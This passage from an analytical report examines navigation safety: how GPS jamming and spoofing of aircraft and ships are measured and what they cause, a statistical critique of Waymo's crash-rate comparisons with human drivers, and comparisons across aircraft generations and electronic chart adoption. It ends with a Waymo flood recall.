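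Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) adds that the directive also covers digital services built into a product, such as navigation systems. The 2022 proposal, as quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, was more specific, mentioning the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A carmaker therefore seems to risk liability if its built-in navigation fails because that supply is faulty. Liability for a single wrong map entry is less clear. The map company can argue that the entry is information, and the injured driver can reply that the service used it to direct the car over the bridge, not to inform a reader.

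## Measurements of interference with satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is better documented than road incidents, which researchers know of mainly from newspapers, with no count of the trips that went well. Airliners and large ships broadcast their positions throughout a journey, and anyone with a suitable receiver can record them. When jamming or spoofing disrupts the navigation equipment, the broadcasts deteriorate or the reported positions jump. Analysts can compare the affected aircraft with all the others that flew through the same airspace.

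### Aircraft broadcasts

*Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, by Lo, Liu and colleagues, reports that nearly every airliner carries ADS-B, which broadcasts the aircraft's GPS position about twice a second. The broadcast includes a quality value, the Navigation Integrity Category, which runs from 0 to 11. At 11, the true position is within 7.5 metres of the reported one, and at 0 it may be more than 20 nautical miles away. EASA treats 7, which means within about 370 metres, as the border between good and bad quality.

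One bad value does not prove jamming, since a receiver can fail by itself. EASA therefore sets four conditions. The region must have had a representative number of flights. Several aircraft must have shown bad values in the same area, and there must be enough of them to support a statistic. Each must also have broadcast good values for long enough earlier in the flight, which excludes aircraft that took off with faulty equipment. EASA then calculates a daily share for each region:

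$$\text{share affected} = \frac{\text{aircraft with a bad value}}{\text{all aircraft that day}}$$

If 60 of 300 aircraft lose navigation quality, the share affected is 20 percent, whether the loss lasts two minutes or two hours. EASA averages these shares over 7 and 30 days and ranks the regions. In the week to 25 November 2026, its list had 43 regions, headed by Ankara, the Emirates, Yangon, Lahore and Jeddah. The list gives only the ranking, so it doesn't show how much higher the share was in Ankara than in Cairo, which ranked last.

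Spoofing is harder to detect because a spoofed receiver may still report good quality. EASA looks for impossible speeds, such as the 36,000 km/h implied when an aircraft's reported position moves 100 kilometres in 10 seconds. But a false signal that shifts the position by 300 metres over a minute adds only 5 metres a second, or about 10 knots, to the apparent speed of a jet flying at 500 knots. The speed test would miss it, so counts made this way are probably too low.

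Lo and colleagues describe other signs, such as several aircraft apparently in the same place at once, or a gap opening between an aircraft's height measured by GPS and by air pressure. They found circular false tracks, 2 to 11 kilometres across in Russia and 60 to 400 metres across in Myanmar. They infer from the sizes and speeds of these tracks that the spoofers are targeting different kinds of drone and missile. Airliners pick up the signals because they fly high, within radio range of a large area.

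The method also works only where airliners are flying, so a map of interference can show none over a war zone that airliners are avoiding. Lo and colleagues detected spoofing near the border between India and Pakistan almost daily from mid-2024, but it briefly disappeared from their data in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries were fighting in the air. They think this happened because airliners had left the area, not because the spoofing had stopped.

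Even for a single event in busy airspace, counts of affected aircraft differ widely. On the evening of 9 November 2026, something disrupted GPS over the North Sea and the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reported a count of around 50 aircraft by the tracking site GPSwise. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) gave the figure in its title, using an analysis of tracking data by John Wiseman, who created the map GPSJAM. Antena 3's *Incidente periculoase deasupra Mării Nordului. 140 de avioane au pierdut semnalul GPS* later reported 140. All three counts may be correct for different areas and different definitions of "affected". Wiseman placed the likely transmitter at sea, north of the island of Texel. A Russian convoy was in the wider area, but his analysis does not establish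 whether it was the source.

### Pilots' reports

The pilots of only seven aircraft, all bound for Schiphol, reported trouble to Dutch controllers that evening. If no other pilots reported trouble, the seven were 5 to 14 percent of the aircraft affected, depending on which count is used.

*GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz 2026), a presentation to an ICAO workshop in Lima, gives a similar figure for a longer period. Each month from December 2025 to May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6 and 8.1 percent of the jamming and spoofing events that monitoring detected. The data seem to come from Poland, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

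The changes from month to month are more worrying than the low percentages. In December, pilots filed 41 reports and monitoring detected 1,568 events. In March, they filed 94 reports and monitoring detected 1,174. Anyone relying on the pilots would have concluded that interference had more than doubled, when it had fallen by a quarter. (The presentation has identical detection figures for February and April, which looks like a copying error, but this comparison doesn't use them.)

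The most quoted statistics on interference come from reports of this kind. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), announced with its 2025 safety report that reported jamming had risen by 67 percent and reported spoofing by 193 percent. IATA's announcement compares 2025 with 2023, but *3 Emerging Technologies to Outsmart Aircraft GPS Spoofing/Jamming*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, presents the figures as the rise from 2024 to 2025. Over two years, the increases come to about 29 percent a year for jamming and 71 percent for spoofing. That is still fast growth, but some of it could be due to more reporting rather than more interference.

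Reporting rules also affect the totals. India made reporting mandatory in November 2023 and had collected 1,951 cases two years later, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. That is fewer than three a day, although spoofing occurs on India's border almost every day. EASA now lets airlines skip reports of jamming that had no effect on safety, because the paperwork had become a burden and the broadcasts give a fuller count, but it still wants every case of spoofing reported. Where airlines skip those jamming reports, spoofing will seem to grow faster than jamming even if the actual rates of both stay the same.

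Rediff's *GPS Interference* reported an IATA estimate of 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025. One flight can lose GPS several times, so fewer than 5.9 percent of flights may have been affected.

### Ships' tracks

Large ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Its data are poorer than aircraft data. Lo and colleagues note that an AIS message reports accuracy only as high or low, and that minutes can pass between messages. If positions stop arriving, the ship may have lost GPS or a shore station may have missed the signal. They also found a ship near the Polish port of Gdynia whose reported positions bunched together and then jumped into the harbour. Its equipment had probably been estimating the position without GPS, as the Royal Majesty's did.

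On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in nearby waters, according to the shipping intelligence company Windward, cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports, and others at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a competitor, counted 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March. Its count is lower despite covering a longer period, so the two companies must be using different areas or definitions. Both counts show a sudden, severe disruption, but neither can safely be compared with a count from another source.

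Windward's figures are better for following a trend, provided its method stays the same. In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026). That was 0.9 percent more than in the previous quarter, but the number of different vessels affected rose by 11.7 percent, to 124,235. On average, each affected vessel had about four incidents during the quarter.

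Evidence of interference is most convincing when several independent sources record the same event. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a case from late on 29 January 2026, when seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, radioed that they had lost GPS. Aircraft broadcasts and fixed government receiving stations also showed disturbances within the same hour. One container ship's track implied a speed of over 100 knots. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. The night was clear and all the ships reached port safely.

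### What is known about MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia, 304 metres long, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The day before, the British office that issues security warnings to shipping had reported several hours of interference across that part of the Red Sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025). The ship's AIS track before the grounding contained large jumps, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that one jump placed the ship some 80 kilometres inland.

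Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, reviewed the data and blamed GPS interference for the grounding of the MSC Antonia. Windward had already reached much the same conclusion. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, quotes Pole Star's vice president, Steve Bomgardner, who calls the interference jamming but describes spoofing, in which a receiver accepts false signals as genuine.

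The track is good evidence that the ship's AIS was transmitting false positions, but it does not confirm that interference caused the grounding. It does not show which display the officers were using, whether they checked it against radar, or whether the steering and engines were working. Interference was also so common in the area that a ship grounding for an unrelated reason might well have left a disturbed track. Windward had counted more than 180 affected vessels there in the first three months of the year.

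Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, written by a researcher on maritime systems, adds that the false positions disoriented the crew and that the salvage took more than five weeks. The crucial point is what the crew believed, which only the officers or the ship's voyage recorder could establish. No official investigation report appears to be public. Spoofing is the most likely explanation for the grounding, but the evidence is far weaker than the NTSB's evidence on the Royal Majesty.

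### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

A false position on a ship mostly misleads the people and the autopilot, but on an airliner it also affects systems that seem unrelated to navigation. The fullest description of these effects is in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers.

If spoofing moves an aircraft's reported position from the sea to a mountain range, the flight management system shifts the map on the pilots' displays and may gradually steer the aircraft off course. The system also normally selects and tunes nearby radio beacons, which serve as a backup to satellite navigation, and the false position can disrupt that automatic tuning.

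The terrain warning system then falsely warns of a mountain ahead and tells the pilots to pull up. If they do, the aircraft climbs fast into airspace that the controller may have assigned to another aircraft. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings, so the false alarm can also suppress a warning about another aircraft above. ADS-B, which takes its position only from satellites, sends the false position to controllers and other aircraft. Some weather radars use the terrain system's position to filter out ground echoes, and crews have reported that these radars failed to show thunderstorms after spoofing.

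Interference can also set an aircraft's clock wrong. The clock timestamps the text messages that crews exchange with controllers, and if the timestamp is wrong, the ground system may end the connection. Over the ocean, it may also discard the aircraft's automatic position reports. The aircraft then no longer qualifies for reduced spacing, so the controller has to keep other aircraft farther away. Some ground radars also use GPS to time their data, so a controller can lose the radar that would otherwise be used to guide a crew without GPS.

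This list is probably incomplete. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warns in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation* that interference has affected systems that nobody had recognised as depending on satellites.

CANSO describes a false terrain warning that sounded in April 2024 as an aircraft at 1,800 feet was turning towards the runway in clear weather. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without first telling the controller, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them. CANSO also gives figures for controllers' reports from one unnamed region beside a conflict zone. Of the 2,653 reports in 2024, 799 concerned spoofing.

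| Effect (a report can include several) | Reports |
|---|---|
| Crew needed navigation help from the controller | 513 |
| Aircraft's position shifted on its map | 45 |
| Aircraft strayed sideways from its cleared route | 41 |
| Terrain warning sounded | 32 |
| Traffic warning system affected | 24 |
| Aircraft climbed without clearance | 9 |
| Aircraft diverted | 6 |
| Two aircraft came closer than the rules allow | 1 |

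Interference often creates extra work for controllers, who had to help in almost one case in five. The dangerous effect, a sudden climb, occurred in about one in 300 reports. One of the nine climbs brought two aircraft too close together at about 38,000 feet. The true proportion of climbs is probably lower, since crews are more likely to report serious events. Berz and CANSO still consider these climbs the most serious threat, with good reason, because avoiding a collision then depends partly on luck.

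### Why the effects outlast the interference

An aircraft's navigation problems can continue after it leaves the affected area. Berz presents a study by SkAI Data Services of 397 transatlantic flights first spoofed over the Black Sea. About 74 percent were broadcasting a quality value of at least 7 once they had left the area of interference. About another 16 percent recovered over Europe. About 10 percent, or roughly 40 flights, were still broadcasting a value of 0 when they reached the Atlantic, thousands of kilometres from the source.

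Interference can affect navigation even after the genuine signals return, partly because a combined satellite and inertial system can store false corrections. The clock may also stay wrong. Some receivers recover only after a full reset on the ground, which can keep the aircraft from its next flight.

Even the 74 percent may be too optimistic, because the quality value describes the position the aircraft broadcasts and can return to normal while the clock or the terrain warning system is still faulty. The flights that failed to recover were also about to cross an ocean, where there are no ground beacons or radar.

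### How well the defences work

Airlines have so far coped well with losing GPS. If IATA's rate of 59 losses per 1,000 flights applied to all 38.7 million airline flights in 2025, there were about 2.3 million losses. IATA counted 51 airline accidents from all causes that year. Even if GPS loss had caused all of them, which it plainly did not, there would have been about one accident per 45,000 losses. This estimate is rough, leaves out small aircraft such as the Ruidoso air ambulance, and is of little use for judging the risk of spoofing, which is rarer and more dangerous.

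Ground-based aids, such as radio beacons and instrument landing systems, are the best-proven defence. All seven aircraft that reported trouble near Schiphol landed safely with help from controllers and other systems. Undark's *GPS Is Vulnerable. New Technology May Be Required* (2025) describes a Widerøe flight to Vardø, in the far north-east of Norway, that lost GPS in low cloud in September 2025, abandoned its landing and diverted safely to Båtsfjord. CANSO urges countries to keep enough ground-based aids running, and warns that even software meant as a backup increasingly depends on satellites.

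Inertial navigation works well against jamming, but it helps against spoofing only if the aircraft keeps an inertial position that satellite fixes have not corrected. Berz lists the inability to disconnect GPS from other aircraft systems among the problems crews face. In such an aircraft, the inertial position may already include corrections from spoofed GPS fixes, so comparing it with the GPS position may not reveal the spoofing.

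Signal authentication addresses spoofing more directly. The satellite adds a digital signature to its message, and the receiver rejects messages without a valid one. Galileo offers this on its civilian signal. Authentication does not prevent jamming, and it cannot by itself detect a genuine message that someone has relayed late. It has done little for airliners so far. Lo and colleagues note that ADS-B uses only the original civilian GPS signal, which has no signature.

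Manufacturers are working on replacements for satellite navigation. Honeywell is developing software that can find an aircraft's position from camera images, variations in the Earth's magnetic field, or the shape of the ground below. The company says in NBAA's article that the software is still a few years away for business aircraft.

Ships can also fix their position by radar or by a compass bearing on a lighthouse, neither of which depends on satellites. On 1 October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise both methods, along with dead reckoning and navigation by the stars. In August, the cargo ship Saturn reported losing GPS for about 24 hours between Gdańsk and the south of Gotland, according to Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026). An outage that long would be difficult for a crew without practice. These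 methods protect against spoofing only if officers use them routinely, because a false GPS position may give them no reason to suspect a problem.

EASA recommends that pilots check their position against sources other than satellites, listen closely to the controller and follow the manufacturer's instructions for spoofing. The July 2026 revision of its safety bulletin adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers, new training requirements, guidance on the tablets that pilots use for charts, and a call for enough air traffic control capacity (EASA, 2026). CANSO had found no standard wording for reporting interference or an emergency climb. A controller who understands at once why an aircraft is climbing has more time to move other aircraft out of its way. There is little evidence yet on how much the new procedures help.

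No procedure fully solves the problem of false terrain warnings. If crews obey every warning, they will sometimes climb towards other traffic for no reason. But crews who have heard many false warnings may ignore a real one, and CANSO lists this loss of trust among its main concerns. In clear daylight, pilots can look outside and decide. At night or in cloud, they usually cannot tell a false warning from a real one in the few seconds available, and climbing is the safer choice because terrain, unlike other traffic, cannot move out of the way.

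## Comparing accident rates with and without machine navigation

To find out whether machine navigation makes travel safer, researchers need accident rates for similar journeys with and without it. The closest available data come from Waymo's driverless taxis, because federal rules require the company to report its crashes and it chooses to publish its mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also estimates 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82 percent fewer that hurt anyone. The human crash figures are estimates, not observed counts, so the results depend on how Waymo calculates them.

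### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

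The team counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same rate as each driver, but its rate would look twice as high if it were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

The next step adjusts for location, because taxis spend more time than other cars on busy city streets. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown. They do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the taxis have 1.2 crashes per million miles, their rate is 57 percent lower than the human rate before the adjustment and 75 percent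 lower after it.

In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on which crash rate is used for human drivers. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a rate of 1.27 for the whole urban area, including Oakland. That study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American car insurers. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the gap between the two rates, and most of the rest is probably due to differences between the city centre and the wider region. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its human benchmark but only 47 percent below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is too harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury crash Waymo reported but only those human-driver crashes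 that were reported to the police.

To account for unreported crashes, Waymo uses a federal estimate that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. It divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises the rate by 47 percent. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate the human crash rates slightly.

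Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures include collisions in which its car brakes for no reason and the driver behind gets the blame. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where it expected 404 from human drivers. In rear-end crashes the gap was much smaller, 88 against 169. But the comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. If a driver swerves around a stopped taxi and hits a cyclist, the taxi does not appear in the figures. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the rule is consistent, but it would hide any tendency of Waymo's cars to cause such crashes by stopping in awkward places.

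Waymo no longer compares its cars with human drivers on minor scrapes. Since June 2025, operators have had to report damage under $1,000 only for certain kinds of crash, such as those in which their own car struck something (Waymo, 2025), and no human crash statistics follow that rule.

### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

Waymo says that 95 percent fewer serious crashes (94.8 before rounding) amounts to 55 fewer. If *E* is the number expected from human drivers, then:

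$$0.948 \times E = 55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad E \approx 58, \qquad 58 - 55 = 3$$

The headline percentage is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco according to the city figures. Chance can strongly affect a count this small. The standard calculation for rare events gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the long-run average over the same distance. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

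The same calculation can be applied to the company's earlier releases. Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes, a reduction of 47, for the period to March. An older Waymo release reported 92 percent fewer, a reduction of 35, for the period to December 2025.

| Figures up to | Million miles | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 38 | 3 |
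| March 2026 | over 220 | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

Waymo's count of serious crashes did not rise over the last 100 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. That is remarkable if it holds up, but the count may be incomplete. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Recent crashes are the most likely to still be marked "unknown". If three more crashes were later classed as serious, the count would double and the overall reduction would fall to 90 percent.

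### Zero events and the miles needed to compare deaths

In Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's count of serious crashes is zero, which it presents as a reduction of 100 percent. Statisticians handle zeros with the rule of three. If a fleet has on average λ crashes over some distance, the chance that it has none is:

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda}$$

The probability that a fleet has no crashes over a given distance falls to 5 percent when the expected number of crashes, λ, is about 3. If a fleet has no crashes, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its true average over that distance is below about three. Whether this is a good result depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

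| City | Expected from human drivers | Counted | What the zero supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | At least 70 percent fewer |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | At least 16 percent fewer |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | No reduction yet |

Waymo's 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is very weak evidence of greater safety, because an average human driver would have about a 15 percent chance of covering the same mileage without a serious crash.

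The rule also gives the mileage needed to compare fatal crash rates. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. Waymo would need to drive three times that distance, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. With one fatal crash it would need 215 million miles, with two 286 million, and with three 352 million. Showing that its rate was at least 80 percent lower would take 680 million miles without a fatal crash.

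Waymo's 271.3 million miles are thus enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers if its cars have been in one fatal crash, but not quite enough if they have been in two. Human drivers would have been in about six over the same distance. Waymo's cars have been in at least one, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The company does not publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. But it counts them among serious crashes, so there can have been at most three fatal crashes unless a case is still unclassified.

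In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same reasoning to argue that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving. The national rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, the number of miles the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

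Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and could cover the required distance in about 16 months, so one company has nearly overcome the simplest form of the obstacle. The argument still holds in two respects. Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how anyone could establish safety before release, and most of Waymo's miles came from carrying passengers afterwards. Before release, a company has to rely on other evidence, which it sets out in a safety case. A precise estimate also takes many more miles than a simple comparison. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's present pace, and the software would change many times in that period. Waymo already pools the miles from every version since 2020, so the 95 percent figure describes a mixture of past systems, most of which Waymo no longer uses.

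### An independent count

Waymo has an interest in the outcome of its own analysis, but its methods and data are public, and Teoh and colleagues repeated the comparison in a different way. They merged 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Waymo and other companies, into 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of the incidents because a person was driving, the car was off the public road, or there was no real crash. Then they read the narrative for each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

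The researchers found 64 such crashes involving Waymo cars without a driver in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below the human rate, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. The reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82 percent partly because the researchers did not adjust for crashes that people fail to report. They also counted every uncertain case against the driverless cars.

The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 4 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The mismatch between the city and its wider region probably explains much of the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

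The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives. False mileage is unlikely to explain the 68 percent reduction, because Waymo would have had to overstate the figure threefold to cancel it. The narratives are a greater concern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read crash narratives from every company that files them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified only 7 of these, apparently because it relied on the operators' wording.

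This is a reason to be cautious about the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. The researchers identified the striking vehicle from the narratives, and the figure is based on two crashes. However, Jang's own analysis of rear-end crashes, which uses the coded contact points instead, supports the finding. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal.

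These findings can't be extended to Waymo's competitors, which do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, which would be a small burden on the companies.

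### Which drivers and which roads

The average accident rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so critics reasonably ask how Waymo's taxis compare with a careful, sober driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers.

Based on the present count of three serious crashes, those drivers would need a serious-crash rate at least 85 percent below the average to be statistically level with Waymo. Removing drunk drivers from the average would not lower it that much unless they caused most serious crashes, and credible estimates of their share are far lower. Newer cars also explain little of the difference. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that the taxis had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers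 in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

Professional drivers would be a natural comparison, since a passenger who doesn't take a Waymo may well take an Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison for San Francisco, when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, but a million miles is far too few to compare rates of serious injury. The comparison would be worth repeating with today's mileage if the ride-hailing companies released their crash data.

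Differences in driving conditions are harder to account for. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same area, but does not match them by street, hour or weather, so Quartz (2026) is wrong to describe the human drivers as travelling identical routes. Waymo's cars stay on roads that it has mapped in advance, in cities with almost no snow. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If the taxis keep to slower streets, their crashes should cause fewer serious injuries for that reason alone. On the other hand, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that the taxis do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Without mileage broken down by speed limit and hour,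 nobody can tell how far these two biases cancel out.

The comparison excludes freeways, which accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data. Waymo has said it will publish separate freeway results once it has enough miles, but the 2026 freeway ban interrupted the collection of those miles. Until then, the 95 percent figure should not be applied to freeway trips. An average can also hide a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, like those behind the 2026 recalls.

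### Empty cars and harms that are not crashes

Driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share that injured someone rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

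Waymo's best reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent. That largely settles whether the cars crash less, but not how much safety the service provides for each mile someone wants to travel. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, double its rate of 0.67 for all miles but still 64 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77.

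Driverless taxis also prevent crashes only when they replace human driving. At Waymo's reported rate, about five and a half taxi miles result in as many injury crashes as one mile driven by a person, so the service would have to add a lot of traffic to cancel its benefit. But each taxi mile that replaces train travel adds some risk.

Crash data leave out some harms. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. There was no collision, so federal crash-reporting rules did not apply. Human drivers block ambulances too, and no agency counts how often per mile. Such delays cannot be subtracted from the 55 serious crashes avoided. A city that wants to know whether driverless taxis make these delays more common will have to start recording them.

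### Terrain collisions across aircraft generations

Aviation has decades of accident data, but no comparison group of airliners flying the same routes without modern navigation, so analysts usually compare generations of aircraft instead. Airbus sorts jets into four generations in its yearly accident statistics. The second generation had more capable autopilots than the first. The third brought flight management systems and screens with a moving map, and the fourth added computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. Third-generation aircraft have flown into terrain several times less often per flight than second-generation ones, and fourth-generation aircraft have done so even less often.

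A pilot who can see the aircraft's position on a map is less likely to descend into a hillside, so the new equipment probably deserves some of the credit. The size of its share is hard to establish, because airlines don't assign aircraft to routes at random. Suppose that a flight to a poorly equipped airport has ten times the terrain risk of a flight to a good one, whatever the aircraft. Old jets make 60 percent of their flights to poorly equipped airports and new jets make 10 percent. With a risk of 1 at good airports and 10 at poor ones, the averages are:

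$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$$

The new jets look 70 percent safer even though their equipment has had no effect on safety. Real differences between airlines in training, maintenance and air traffic control could distort the comparison in the same way.

Terrain warning systems further complicate the comparison. Airlines fitted them to old and new aircraft alike after the Cali crash, so they made every generation safer at about the same time as training was improving. The Boeing 757 that crashed at Cali was a third-generation aircraft, and its computer helped take it off course. The newest equipment does not rule out such accidents either. In July 2010 an Airblue A321, a fourth-generation Airbus jet with a terrain warning system, hit hills near Islamabad after its crew failed to act on repeated warnings, killing all 152 people aboard.

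The most informative comparison would follow the same aircraft types at the same airlines before and after the aircraft received terrain warnings. This would separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the map display, which the comparison by generation combines.

### Groundings before and after electronic charts

The evidence for ships is weaker. Before electronic charts became compulsory, the Norwegian classification society DNV estimated that they could prevent about a third of groundings. This forecast came from a model of how officers make mistakes, built partly on expert judgement. It assumed that crews would use the equipment more or less as intended, which the crew of the Royal Majesty failed to do before their ship ran aground.

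International rules phased in electronic chart systems (ECDIS) between 2012 and 2018, starting with new passenger ships and tankers and ending with older cargo ships. Comparing the number of groundings before and after those dates would not isolate the effect of ECDIS, because other changes, such as better satellite receivers, newer ships and different trade routes, could also have affected it. The counts are also unreliable, because the crew of a ship that slides off a mudbank undamaged may never report it. Statistics usually give groundings per ship per year, which doesn't account for the fact that a ferry among islands risks running aground every day while a tanker in mid-ocean has no chance of it.

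Because the requirement to carry ECDIS took effect on different dates for different ships, researchers could compare ships with and without it in the same waters and the same year. In 2015, for example, some large cargo ships already had to carry it and others did not. Researchers would have to allow for age, since new ships got the equipment first, and check what each ship carried, because many owners installed ECDIS before their deadline. Ship-tracking data could provide the miles each vessel sailed close to shallow water, which are needed to calculate accident rates. Existing cargo ships under 10,000 tons never had to fit ECDIS, but they make a poor control group because they work close to the coast with small, tired crews and would probably run aground more often whatever charts they used.

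## Recall filings and regulators' orders on driverless taxis

Crash rates don't count cases where a driverless car enters a closed road and leaves without hitting anything, but recall filings record some of them. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, US law requires it to report the defect, the events that led to the finding and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Recalled driverless cars seldom have to be taken in for repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update the software and maps itself, so it has sometimes finished the repair before filing the report.

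Waymo writes these filings itself, without the independent questioning that the crew of the Royal Majesty faced. The filings are therefore good evidence of the failures Waymo admits, but they may leave out others.

### Cars that drove into floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek.

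The sensors detected the water, but the car responded wrongly: it slowed but kept going. Slowing down is sensible for most uncertain hazards because it gives the software more time to assess them and makes a collision less severe. It helps much less with deep water, since the car still ends up in it. Waymo left the report form's space for the cause of the defect blank, so the filing does not explain why the software kept the car moving.

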